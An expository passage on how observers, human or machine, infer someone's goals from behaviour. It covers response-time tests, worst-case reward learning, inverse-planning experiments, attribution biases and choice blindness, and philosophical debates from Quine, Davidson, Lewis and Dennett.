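So far the observer has relied on an exact rule for the noise in people's choices. Without one, the observer cannot tell from choice frequencies alone even which of two options someone prefers on average. Suppose the woman prefers going to the gym by 1 unit on 80 days out of 100. On the other 20 days her knee hurts, and she prefers staying at home by 10 units. She goes on 80% of days, but on average she prefers staying at home by 1.2 units. An observer who assumed the exponential rule would conclude that she prefers going by 1.39 units.

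Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, show that response times can replace the assumption about noise. They rely on a finding from many psychology experiments that people decide faster when the difference between the options is larger. On days when her knee hurts, the woman should decide very quickly to stay at home.

Suppose someone chooses *x* with probability *p*, which is above one half, and otherwise chooses *y*. Let *F*ₓ(*t*) be the share of her *x* choices that take no longer than *t*, and *F*ᵧ(*t*) the same share for *y*. She must like *x* at least as much as *y* on average if

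*F*ᵧ(*t*) ≤ *p*/(1 − *p*) × *F*ₓ(*t*) for every *t*.

In other words, for any time limit, she chooses *x* within it at least as often as she chooses *y*. Since quick choices reflect large differences, large differences in favour of *x* are at least as common as equally large ones in favour of *y*, so the average difference can't favour *y*. The woman with the bad knee fails the test because her fastest choices are all to stay at home. Failing doesn't prove that she prefers home, but it gives the observer reason not to trust the 80%.

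The test still assumes that speed depends on the size of the difference in the same way for both options. A habit could break this assumption, for instance if she set off for the gym without thinking but had to look up the bus times when she wanted a reason to stay. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the test tolerates random variation in response times, as long as the variation doesn't systematically reverse the relationship between speed and the size of the difference. They also prove that data generated by the standard models of noisy choice in economics and psychology pass the test whenever *x* really is preferred, so an observer who believes one of those models won't miss a real preference by using the test.

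With stronger assumptions, response times can reveal preferences between options that a person never compared. If the noise is symmetric, and someone chooses tea over coffee slowly but tea over milk quickly, she likes coffee more than milk. Speed here should be measured by a percentile of her response times, which depends on how often she chooses tea in each comparison, rather than by the average.

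For someone who looks ahead, response times have the same limitation as choices. A quick decision to go to the gym shows a large gap between the total values of going and staying, but not how much of that gap comes from the trip and how much from what follows, so *D* remains unknown.

### Acting without choosing one explanation

An observer can also keep every explanation that fits and look for an action that is acceptable under all of them. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat every demonstration or answer as a condition that the true reward function must meet. The reward functions that meet all the conditions form the feasible set. They recommend the action whose worst possible loss over this set is smallest, whereas most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as the true reward function.

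Suppose the helper has to decide whether to drive the woman to the gym on her last day. The reward for going exceeds the reward for staying by 1.39 − 0.9*D*. If he has learned, perhaps by asking her, that *D* is between −1 and 1, then going is better by between 0.49 and 2.29. He can be sure that he should drive her, even though he still doesn't know her rewards.

If *D* could be anywhere from −1 to 3, driving her might be better than not driving her by up to 2.29 or worse by up to 1.31. Driving her therefore has the smaller worst-case loss, 1.31. He could reduce the worst expected loss to 0.83 by tossing a weighted coin and driving her with a probability of 64%.

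Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. In the example, it is zero for the narrower range of *D* and 0.83 for the wider one. Skalse and Abate's condition shows only whether the ambiguity makes a difference, not how much. A helper can use the uninformativeness value to decide whether to act now or ask another question first.

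The same approach can select a reward function, but the one with the smallest worst-case error may not be in the feasible set. If the helper knew that *D* was either 0 or 10, the safest estimate would be 5, which he would know to be false. Using that estimate may be sensible for limiting errors, but it would be a mistake to read it as a description of what she wants.

Worst-case reasoning gives the most extreme explanations in the set as much influence as the most ordinary ones. A Bayesian helper would instead weight each explanation by its posterior probability. With either prior above, he would drive her to the gym, because going is better on average. But his chance of being wrong would be 4% with the narrow prior and 43% with the wide one, and he could never learn from her ordinary choices which prior to use.

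Neither method helps if the true goal is missing from the set. If the woman is biased towards the present but the helper assumes she is noisily rational, he may exclude what she actually wants before he applies either method.

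## How do people read goals from behaviour, and how reliable are they?

People infer goals by assuming that others act fairly efficiently and asking which goal would make the observed action sensible. This assumption and their background knowledge let them settle on one explanation within seconds, although many other explanations fit. Observers who make the same assumptions tend to agree, but they can all be wrong. The person they are watching can't always correct them, because she may not know why she acted as she did.

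### Infants and a jumping circle

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested whether infants expect others to act efficiently. Infants watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. After the rectangle was removed, they looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it went straight across, although the jump was familiar and the straight path was new. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so these infants had probably expected the shorter route.

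Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, report the same pattern in nine-month-olds. They explain it by a "principle of rational action", under which a goal explains an action only if the action seems the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances. They suggest that infants apply this principle by representing only the jump, the obstacle and the end point, without any idea of what the circle wants or believes. They admit that their evidence doesn't rule out that infants attribute wants to the circle.

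### Working back from a route

The leading account of how people infer goals is called inverse planning. On this account, an observer has a mental model of how someone with a given goal would plan, and uses Bayes' rule to run it backwards:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

Suppose a woman is walking towards a long wall with a café and a station behind it. She can go through a gap in the wall or walk round the end. An observer at first thinks the two places are equally likely to be her goal. He assumes that she is noisily rational, with λ = 1, and that each minute of walking lowers her utility by 1 unit.

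| Her goal | Time if she walks round | Time through the gap | Chance that she walks round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 73% |
| Station | 12 minutes | 9 minutes | 5% |

She walks round instead of taking the shortcut through the gap, so the probability that she is going to the café rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05), or about 94%. If the wall had no gap, she would have to walk round to reach either place, and the probability would stay at 50%.

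His prior matters too. If he had at first thought the station nine times as likely as the café, perhaps because it was rush hour, he would now give the café only a 63% probability.

### The maze experiments

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested this account with animated dots moving through simple mazes. They told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations, each of which stopped before the alien reached any of three marked places, and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each one. Some mazes had a wall with a gap. When an alien went round such a wall, participants, like the observer above, gave a lower probability to the goal that it could have reached faster through the gap.

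In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien travel to the same place from one or more starting points and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with four models. Three used inverse planning but allowed different kinds of goal. The fourth used a simple rule that the goal is probably whatever the alien has just moved towards. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's predictions matched the ratings perfectly.

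| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Simple rule: the latest move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most of the paths headed fairly directly for one goal. It failed when an alien's latest steps were ambiguous but its earlier route was not. In some of these cases, people rated one goal nearly twice as likely as another because of how the alien had passed the wall several steps earlier. The third experiment is stronger evidence for inverse planning, since the simple rule did much worse there.

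No single model best matched people's judgments in all three experiments. People may consider different kinds of goal in different tasks, as Baker and colleagues conclude, but a framework that allows a different set of goals for each task is also easier to fit to the data. The first two experiments made the task easier for participants by marking the possible goals. In ordinary life, observers have to think of the possible goals themselves.

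Later studies have extended the approach to less artificial actions. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), for example, 60 people watched an agent act on blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it was trying to make, or inferred its actions. An inverse planning model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.88.

### What effort reveals

In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that from an early age, people expect others to maximise rewards minus costs. They call this theory naive because it is ordinary people's theory of how others act, not a scientific one. It can be useful even though real choices often depart from it, just as our imperfect everyday understanding of physics helps us catch a ball.

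The theory lets an observer learn what someone wants from how much effort she makes. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), 80 infants watched an animated character cross barriers, ramps or gaps to reach two others. In the barrier version, it would jump a low barrier but not a medium one to reach one character, and a medium barrier but not a high one to reach the other. It reached both equally often, so the infants couldn't tell its preference by counting. The character then chose between the two on level ground. The infants looked for 27 seconds on average when it chose the one it had made less effort to reach, and for 22 seconds when it chose the other.

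Five-year-olds can make more complicated inferences of this kind. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment with two puppets, one that preferred crackers to cookies and one that liked them equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took the cookies. When the experimenters asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb. In a similar experiment, a puppet took crackers when both snacks were equally far away, but took cookies when the cookies were closer. Children said it preferred crackers.

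Several combinations of costs and rewards can fit the same behaviour. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people therefore assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other possibilities only when that assumption doesn't explain the behaviour.

The default assumption fails for the woman who goes to the gym on 80% of days and leaves it on 50%. Under every reward function that fits her choices, the rewards for setting off and coming home add up to 1.39 more than the rewards for staying in each place. An observer who assumed she disliked both trips could not explain this, so he would have to suppose that she enjoys at least one.

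### Agreement is not accuracy

As with the walks past the doughnut shop, the correlations in these experiments show how well a model predicts people's judgements, not how often those judgements are right. The aliens in the mazes had no goals of their own and followed paths that the experimenters had drawn. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) reports that observers are rarely unanimous and are less certain about goals than about relationships between agents.

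One way to test accuracy is to show people behaviour with an obvious cause other than the actor's attitude. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked 51 American students to read a short exam essay for or against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba. Some students learned that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that the exam question had specified it. The students then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for).

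| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The exam question specified the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

When students knew that the side had been assigned, the difference between the scores fell only by half. If they had considered the assigned essays uninformative, both scores in the second row would have been about the same. The tendency to infer an attitude from behaviour that the situation explains is called correspondence bias. The group that read an assigned essay for Castro had only ten students, and their estimates varied far more than those of the other groups. Some apparently took the essay at face value, while others almost ignored it.

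Students who infer a writer's attitude from an assigned essay are not necessarily reasoning badly. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, points out that even an assigned essay can be evidence of the writer's attitude. Suppose attitudes run from −4 to 4, and writers compromise halfway between their own view and the assigned one. If an instructor asks for an essay at 2, a writer whose own view is 2 will write one at 2, while a writer whose view is −2 will write one at 0. A wholehearted essay therefore suggests that the writer agrees with it. It would be uninformative only if the instructor assigned sides without regard to the writers' views and the assignment influenced all writers so strongly that their own views made no difference.

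Jennings turned this into a Bayesian model and tested it on 127 students. On average, the students placed people who wrote assigned essays at −0.56 and 1.16, and the model gave −0.50 and 1.21. The figures match partly because Jennings chose the strength of the assignment that fitted best, but the match shows that the students' answers could follow sensibly from their assumptions.

But those assumptions are probably wrong. Jennings cites research in which participants wrote essays arguing for assigned positions and others guessed the writers' attitudes. The guesses were closer to the essays than to the attitudes the writers reported. Observers seem to underestimate how readily people will argue for something they don't believe. *The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire* similarly attributes this bias to overlooking or dismissing the power of situations, not to believing that people have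 stable characters. In the terms used for machines, the observers' model of behaviour is misspecified.

### How large and how widespread are the biases?

People in different cultures explain behaviour differently. In a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, children and adults in Chicago and in Mysore, India, described and explained good and bad things that people they knew had done. American adults mentioned general traits, such as carelessness, about twice as often as Indian adults, who mentioned the context, such as someone's duties or social role, about twice as often as the Americans. Eight-year-olds in the two countries differed much less, which suggests that people learn these habits of explanation. American adults also favoured traits when they explained incidents that Indian participants had described, so the difference wasn't simply due to different incidents.

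Miller's study doesn't show which group was more accurate, because nobody knew the real causes of the incidents. *Ability or luck*, a review of how people explain others' success, describes collectivistic societies as less vulnerable to correspondence bias, but Jennings notes that only some studies comparing cultures find a difference in the bias. Some of the differences may arise because people in different countries start with different assumptions about what others think, even if they reason in the same way.

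The basic bias seems robust. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a large project with participants from all six populated continents, repeated an essay experiment. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the bias appeared reliably across laboratories, and that the project's results generally varied little between samples. This is compatible with Miller's findings, because people who usually mention circumstances when they explain an incident may still infer too much from an essay.

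The evidence for another well-known bias, the actor-observer asymmetry, is much weaker. Psychologists long believed that people explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle combined the results of 173 published studies and found an average effect between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, which is close to zero. The asymmetry appeared for bad events but reversed for good ones. People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and credit themselves for their successes, which looks more like self-flattery than a general difference between actors and observers.

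Malle's result means we shouldn't assume observers always exaggerate the role of character. It doesn't undermine the essay experiments, because those experiments don't compare how people explain their own behaviour with how they explain other people's.

### Does the agent know better?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe what causes their own choices, and infer the causes much as an outsider would. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and virtually all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked.

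In another study from 1977, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked 128 students to judge a job applicant from a file. They varied details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee in an interview. The students then said how much each detail had influenced them. Except for judgments of her intelligence, their answers were barely related to the effects the researchers measured. But the answers closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file. The students seem to have relied on the same common beliefs about what influences people.

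Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that this was an unfair test. Nisbett and his colleagues could measure the effect of a detail by comparing groups, but each student saw only one version of the file. A shopper who said she chose the stockings for their texture may also have been partly right. If she examined the pairs from left to right, the last one might have felt best to her because of its position. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about their own feelings and plans. Their argument therefore casts more doubt on people's explanations of why they want something than on their reports of what they want.

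A 2005 Swedish experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues raised doubts about that as well. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked participants to explain their choice. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph before asking. Participants immediately noticed only 13% of the swaps, and no more than 26% even counting those who said later that they had suspected something. Many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only this face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this choice blindness.

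The researchers later found the same effect outside the laboratory. In a supermarket, 180 shoppers tasted pairs of jams or smelled pairs of teas, chose one of each pair, and then tried their choice again. The researchers had secretly swapped the samples, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even with very different flavours, such as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. In another experiment with faces, people who had received the wrong photograph were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. So asking someone to explain a choice can change what she prefers.

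People can have preferences and still show choice blindness. The choices were unimportant, the faces were often similar, and participants had no reason to suspect a trick. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but helped some participants recall in detail how they had made their choice before asking for their reasons. These participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% for the others. People can therefore report more accurately when an interviewer helps them remember what they did than when they have to give a reason on the spot.

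### Where shared assumptions fail

A hidden constraint can mislead an observer. Suppose the woman at the wall is pushing a pram that doesn't fit through the gap. She has to walk round the wall whether she wants the café or the station, so her route is no evidence of her goal. But an observer who can't see the pram is 94% confident that she is going to the café. If she then turns towards the station, he may conclude that she has changed her mind. People in the maze experiments switched the goal they attributed to an alien just as readily when it went round the wall and then turned towards a different place. The observer might never discover his mistake, because a hidden obstacle and a change of mind can produce the same path.

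Unusual beliefs cause the same problem. Csibra and Gergely point out that explaining an action by the real circumstances fails when someone acts on a false belief. The observer has to work out which circumstances would make the action sensible, then suppose that the person believes they are real. If the observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the woman doesn't know about the gap, his confidence that the café is her goal falls from 94% to 71%.

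She may also have avoided the gap for a social reason, such as a quarrel with someone standing there. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) notes that standard experiments leave out such considerations, even for everyday actions that people usually perform around others. In its own experiments, the model that best matched people's judgements combined the value of the goal and the physical effort with drawbacks that depended on the relationship. A stranger who didn't know about the quarrel could not take it into account.

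People also apply their usual assumptions to unfamiliar agents. In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, participants judged the attitudes of humans and robots who gave speeches on assigned sides. They inferred attitudes from both groups' speeches, but this bias was stronger for the robots, whose attitudes they also judged more confidently.

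## Is there a fact about what someone wants beyond the explanations that fit?

In most of the cases described so far, there probably is a fact about what the person wants, because most of the ambiguity comes from how little the observer has seen. Philosophers disagree about whether there is still such a fact when two explanations fit everything about a person, including what she would do in situations that never arise and what goes on in her brain.

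Saying that an observer can't know which explanation is true is different from saying that nothing makes either of them true. If someone tossed a coin in 1850 and nobody looked at it, it still landed heads or tails, though nobody can now know which. But there is no fact about whether Sherlock Holmes had an even number of hairs, because Conan Doyle never settled the matter and nothing else could.

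The three women who go to the gym equally often are like the coin. They would behave differently from one another on the day before a move to another city, and that is a fact about them even if they never move. Explanations that predict the same behaviour in every environment are harder cases. For example, one woman pursues her health fairly well, and another wants to be ill but plans as if she wanted to be healthy.

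### Quine's rabbit

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that nothing makes one translation of a language the right one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his thought experiment, in which a translator meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to another rabbit and no to an owl.

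The speaker would give the same answers if the word meant "undetached rabbit part", since every rabbit comes with its parts. The translator could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would seem to support "rabbit". But the translator also had to translate "is the same as", and the original phrase might instead mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". Quine thought that a translator could always protect a rival translation by changing how other expressions are translated.

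The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that different theories of physics, like different translations, can fit all possible evidence, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation stays open even after we choose a theory of physics and treat it as true. Two translators who accept the same theory, and so agree about every fact of nature, can still attribute different beliefs to the speaker. Quine held that all facts depend on physical facts, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translator is right.

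Quine's argument also needs the premise that only facts about how people are disposed to respond are relevant to meaning. Someone who thinks the brain matters too can agree that behaviour leaves translation open but deny that all the physical facts together do. The philosopher Robert Kirk similarly objected that if Quine assumes correct translation requires only matching responses, he has nearly assumed his conclusion, and that without this assumption the conclusion doesn't follow.

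Other critics point out that the conclusion would also apply to a speaker's own words, so there would be no fact about what she herself means. By the same reasoning, there might be no fact for the woman to know about why she goes to the gym. The evidence that people explain their own choices badly doesn't support this idea. The shoppers who overlooked the position of the stockings were wrong about what had influenced them, and they could be wrong about that only if something had influenced them.

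Even if Quine was right that no fact settles whether a speaker means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", this may matter little for goals, because anyone who brings him a rabbit also brings him its undetached parts. Nick Bostrom argues in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that indeterminacy is a matter of degree, and probably not a very high degree. Quine himself thought that translation works perfectly well in practice. In his view, a translator should choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier, but she shouldn't think she has discovered the correct translation.

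### Davidson's principle of charity

Quine's student Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could simultaneously work out what a person means and what she believes. A woman says "Es regnet" partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what she thinks about the weather, so her remark depends on two unknowns, as the commuter's umbrella does. Her wants are a third unknown, since they also affect what she says and does.

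Davidson's solution was a principle of charity. The interpreter should make the speaker as intelligible as he can, which usually means assuming that she is rational and that her beliefs and desires are much like his own. If she says "Es regnet" when it is raining, he assumes that she has noticed the rain and concludes that the sentence means that it is raining. He then checks this against what she says on other days.

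The principle of charity doesn't always single out one interpretation. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can say that she believes emeralds are green and uses "blue" to mean green, or that she means blue and has a false belief about emeralds. Davidson thought that no fact makes one of these interpretations right and the other wrong, as long as the interpreter sticks to one and adjusts the rest to match.

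Unlike Quine, Davidson didn't infer that there are no facts about meaning. He compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. The comparison fits some ambiguities in goals well. For example, adding 5 to every reward changes only the numbers.

But switching between the two temperature scales doesn't change what anyone should do, whereas a helper who thinks that the woman wants to be healthy will do the opposite of one who thinks that she wants to be ill. Davidson could answer that these interpretations are not equally good, because she is much harder to understand if she wants to be ill and fails so reliably. The principle of charity would then serve as what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

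### Lewis's six principles

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gives the interpreter far more information. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his brain, including how he would have behaved in other circumstances. The task is to derive from these facts what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?" rather than how anyone could work them out in practice.

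His answer is that they do so through six principles, of which two apply directly to wants:

- Charity: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, by our lights, allowing for the life he has led. If he has had misleading evidence, we should expect him to make the mistakes that we would have made. He may also have learned to like raw eel.
- Rationalisation: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make it a good thing for his arm to go up at that moment.

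The other four connect his attitudes with his language. For instance, he should normally try to say only what is true, and his beliefs should be the same whether we state them in his words or in ours.

For Lewis, these principles are part of what the words "belief" and "desire" mean. A state that regularly led Karl away from something would not count as a desire for it. Similarly, there is little reason to call a state that reliably leads the woman to the gym a dislike of it. This is a reason to reject the explanation that she always picks what she dislikes more, even though it fits her choices perfectly.

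Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy remains when no interpretation satisfies all the principles and several compromises are reasonable, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two very different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would only show that we had not yet found all the principles.

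Nine years later he showed how much depends on charity. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, proves that without it, very different interpretations can make equally good sense of everything a person does in response to her evidence. An interpreter can swap things the person will never observe, as long as he changes her beliefs and her desires together. Suppose a woman can send £20 a month to a charity abroad or keep it, which is worth 5 units to her. Nothing she will ever experience depends on what becomes of the money. The numbers here adapt an example from Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*:

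| What becomes of the money | Ordinary interpretation: chance, value | Perverse interpretation: chance, value |
|---|---|---|
| It buys medicine | 1/2, 9 | 1/6, 3 |
| It pays for an office | 1/3, 6 | 1/3, 6 |
| Someone steals it | 1/6, 3 | 1/2, 9 |
| Expected value of giving | 7 | 7 |

She gives under both interpretations, because 7 is more than 5. New evidence doesn't distinguish them either. If she stops giving after a newspaper reports thefts, the perverse interpretation is that she took the report as a sign that the money was buying medicine, which she cares about less. The same swap works for any evidence she could receive.

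Lewis again relied on charity to choose between interpretations that fit equally well, but he added that charity favours thoughts about natural properties. A property is natural to the extent that the things that share it really are alike. We should interpret people as thinking about fairly natural properties unless something shows otherwise. For example, someone who knows she was born on a Tuesday might want a long life. Or she might want a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Both desires lead her to look after herself in the same way, but Lewis says that she has the first because it is the more natural thing to want.

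How simple an explanation is depends on the language it is written in. Naturalness helps here, since Lewis would require a language whose basic words stand for natural properties. But naturalness doesn't rule out every bad explanation, because illness is about as natural a property as health, and theft is about as natural as medicine. To exclude the perverse donor, Lewis has to rely on the rest of the principle of charity, his idea of what is reasonable to believe and want. He also admits that there is no solution unless the difference between natural and unnatural properties is objective, which many philosophers doubt.

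### Dennett's real patterns

Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its moves from its circuits or its program, but it is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, and held that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways the stance predicts well. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains that there is an objective fact about how well the stance works for a given system and observer.

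In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs and desires to patterns in data. A pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item, even if the description has exceptions. Suppose a woman went to the gym on all but ten of 100 days. A day-by-day record of whether she went takes 100 bits. "She wants to keep fit, so she goes every day" is a short rule, and listing its ten exceptions takes about 44 bits.

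A second observer thinks she also wants to avoid someone who trains there on certain days. His rule is 18 bits longer, but it leaves only five exceptions, which take 26 bits to list. The two descriptions are equally long, and the observers disagree about which absences were deliberate and which were lapses. If their future predictions were also equally accurate, Dennett would say that both patterns were real and that no deeper fact made one of them correct. He thought such ties were very unlikely.

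In this example a tie would be easy to break. If the person she may be avoiding left the gym, the second observer would expect her to miss fewer days. A tie would suggest that there is no fact about what she wants only if no test like this could break it.

Dennett's standard also has trouble with the explanation that the woman wants to do whatever she does, because that explanation is never wrong and is among the simplest that fit. The best reason to reject this explanation is that nobody can use it to predict her behaviour without already knowing it, whereas "she wants to keep fit" suggests what she might do if the gym closed.

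### Looking inside the head

Realists about the mind think all this overemphasises behaviour. They hold that wants are inner states that cause what people do, and that two people could behave identically because of different states.

Two robots might always go to the charging station and never to the window. One stores a number for each place and goes to the place with the higher number. The other follows a fixed list of movements. An engineer can tell them apart by opening them up. If she raises the window's number above the charging station's, the first robot goes to the window, but the second has no such number to change. It seems reasonable to say that only the first has anything like a goal, although they made the same journeys.

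The usual reply is that inner states need interpreting too, as with Alice's thinking at the poker table. The engineer has found a number that sends the robot to the charging station, but calling it a measure of how much the robot wants to be there already assumes that the robot pursues what it wants. Lewis's proof makes the point more general, because the swap between medicine and theft still works even if the interpreter knows what causes every inner state and what each state causes.

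Elliott argues that if beliefs and desires are separate states in the brain, this helps somewhat to tell interpretations apart, since we could ask what the woman would do with the same beliefs and different desires. Suppose a third interpretation says she thinks that theft and office costs are equally likely and that medicine is impossible, and that she values theft and office costs at 7 each and medicine at 5. Giving is again worth 7. But with these desires and the ordinary beliefs, giving would be worth only 6, so this interpretation and the ordinary one assign different roles to her inner states. The perverse interpretation in the table passes the test because it swaps medicine and theft everywhere, so every combination of beliefs and desires gives the same result.

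The realist can still reply that the woman has seen medicine in her own bathroom, and that the mental state she has when she sees it is presumably the one she uses to think about medicine abroad. On the perverse interpretation, that state would have to represent medicine when she can see it and theft when she can't. We need some principle against such artificial categories to learn anything about unobserved objects, so this does not seem to be a special problem for goals. Facts inside the head could therefore settle most disputes that people actually have about each other's motives, if we knew how to read them.

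They would not settle all disputes about mistakes. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares a person with a faulty pocket calculator. In a normal calculator, a certain electrical state means that a particular number is in a particular register. The state means the same in the faulty one, even if it has the wrong effects there, because its meaning depends on its role in calculators of that type. Likewise, a person can want fame even if her state doesn't lead her to seek it, as long as the same state usually leads other people to do so.

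This lets an interpreter call one woman's habit a mistake because the same want leads most people to do something else. It doesn't work for errors that nearly everyone makes. If almost everyone puts off dull tasks for too long, then doing so is part of the normal role of the states involved, and comparing the woman with other people won't reveal an error.

### Mindless economics

Economists have had a similar argument about whether preferences are anything more than patterns of choice. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whose model of temptation described the two diners, defend a version of revealed preference theory. They argue that economic models describe choices, not the brain, so discoveries about the brain can't refute them. On this view, saying that the first diner finds cake tempting means that she would choose a restaurant that doesn't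 serve it.

A comment on Econlib (2006) accepts Gul and Pesendorfer's logic, since research on cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objects that they write almost as if economics were about something else by definition. The objection seems fair. If an economist says students leave school early because they dislike studying, evidence that the students underestimated the value of a degree would count against that explanation, even if the model predicted their choices.

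Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism Versus Behaviourism in Economics*, defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real but unobservable, like electrons. They argue that it fits scientific practice better than behaviourism, which they define as the view that preferences and beliefs are only ways of redescribing behaviour. They also reject the idea that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states.

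Physicists believe in electrons partly because they explain many kinds of experiment, and preferences could be tested in the same way. If a preference estimated from someone's purchases also predicted how quickly she decided, how hard she worked and what she said in a survey, it would be more than a summary of her purchases. Economists already use some such evidence. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics has content that no choice procedure can reveal, and that it makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices.

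In *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, Clarke (2020) replies to Dietrich and List. Many mentalists define a mental state by what it does, and Clarke argues that this reduces their hypotheses to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. The objection works against someone who says only that some inner state leads from low prices to purchases, because anyone who buys at low prices has such a state. It is weaker against someone who can identify the state separately and change it, as the engineer did with the robot's number.

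### What representation theorems leave open

Savage's theorem, which we used earlier to turn Mr Smith's bets into a probability that his wife would live, is a representation theorem. Such theorems prove that if someone's preferences follow certain rules, we can describe that person as maximising expected utility. This may seem to support the view that choices can determine beliefs and desires, but critics point out that fitting the description doesn't show that anything in the person corresponds to it.

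In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) makes this point about beliefs. The same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, suppose we multiply each of the commuter's probabilities by 9 and add 1. If she thinks rain is as likely as not, her beliefs in rain and in no rain both become 5.5. They add up to 11, although her belief that it will either rain or not is 10. She still takes her umbrella on exactly the same days if we also change her rule for choosing, so that she subtracts 1 from each belief and divides the result by 9 before weighing the outcomes.

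The commuter's new numbers might differ from the old ones only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius. *Realism and representations in decision theory* is about when two such descriptions are different psychological theories and when they are two ways of writing the same one. The new numbers seem to be another way of writing the same theory, because anyone can convert them back. They would describe a different psychology only if something in her head used one set of numbers and not the other, and her choices don't show whether anything does.

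In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that we should not use representation theorems to say what beliefs and utilities are. In a draft, *Rejecting Representationalism*, they also reject recent attempts to defend this use. One difficulty is that the theorems don't apply to people whose preferences break the rules the theorems assume. Even for people who follow those rules, defining "utility" as whatever number the theorem produces leaves it unclear why a helper should care about utility.

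Elliott adds that the theorems start from a complete ranking of options, which choices can't provide even for a perfectly rational person. Suppose a woman has 100 options this evening and picks her favourite. To learn how she ranks the 83rd and 84th, we would have to know what she would do if those were the only two. But if she found that she could do only those two things all evening, she would conclude that something very strange had happened. Her choice would reflect her new beliefs, so it would be poor evidence of what she prefers now.

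### What the observer should do

Almost all of these views give an observer reason to run any remaining test that could separate the explanations. Even a strict behaviourist wants to know what the woman would do on her last day. The views differ on what the observer should do when no such tests remain.

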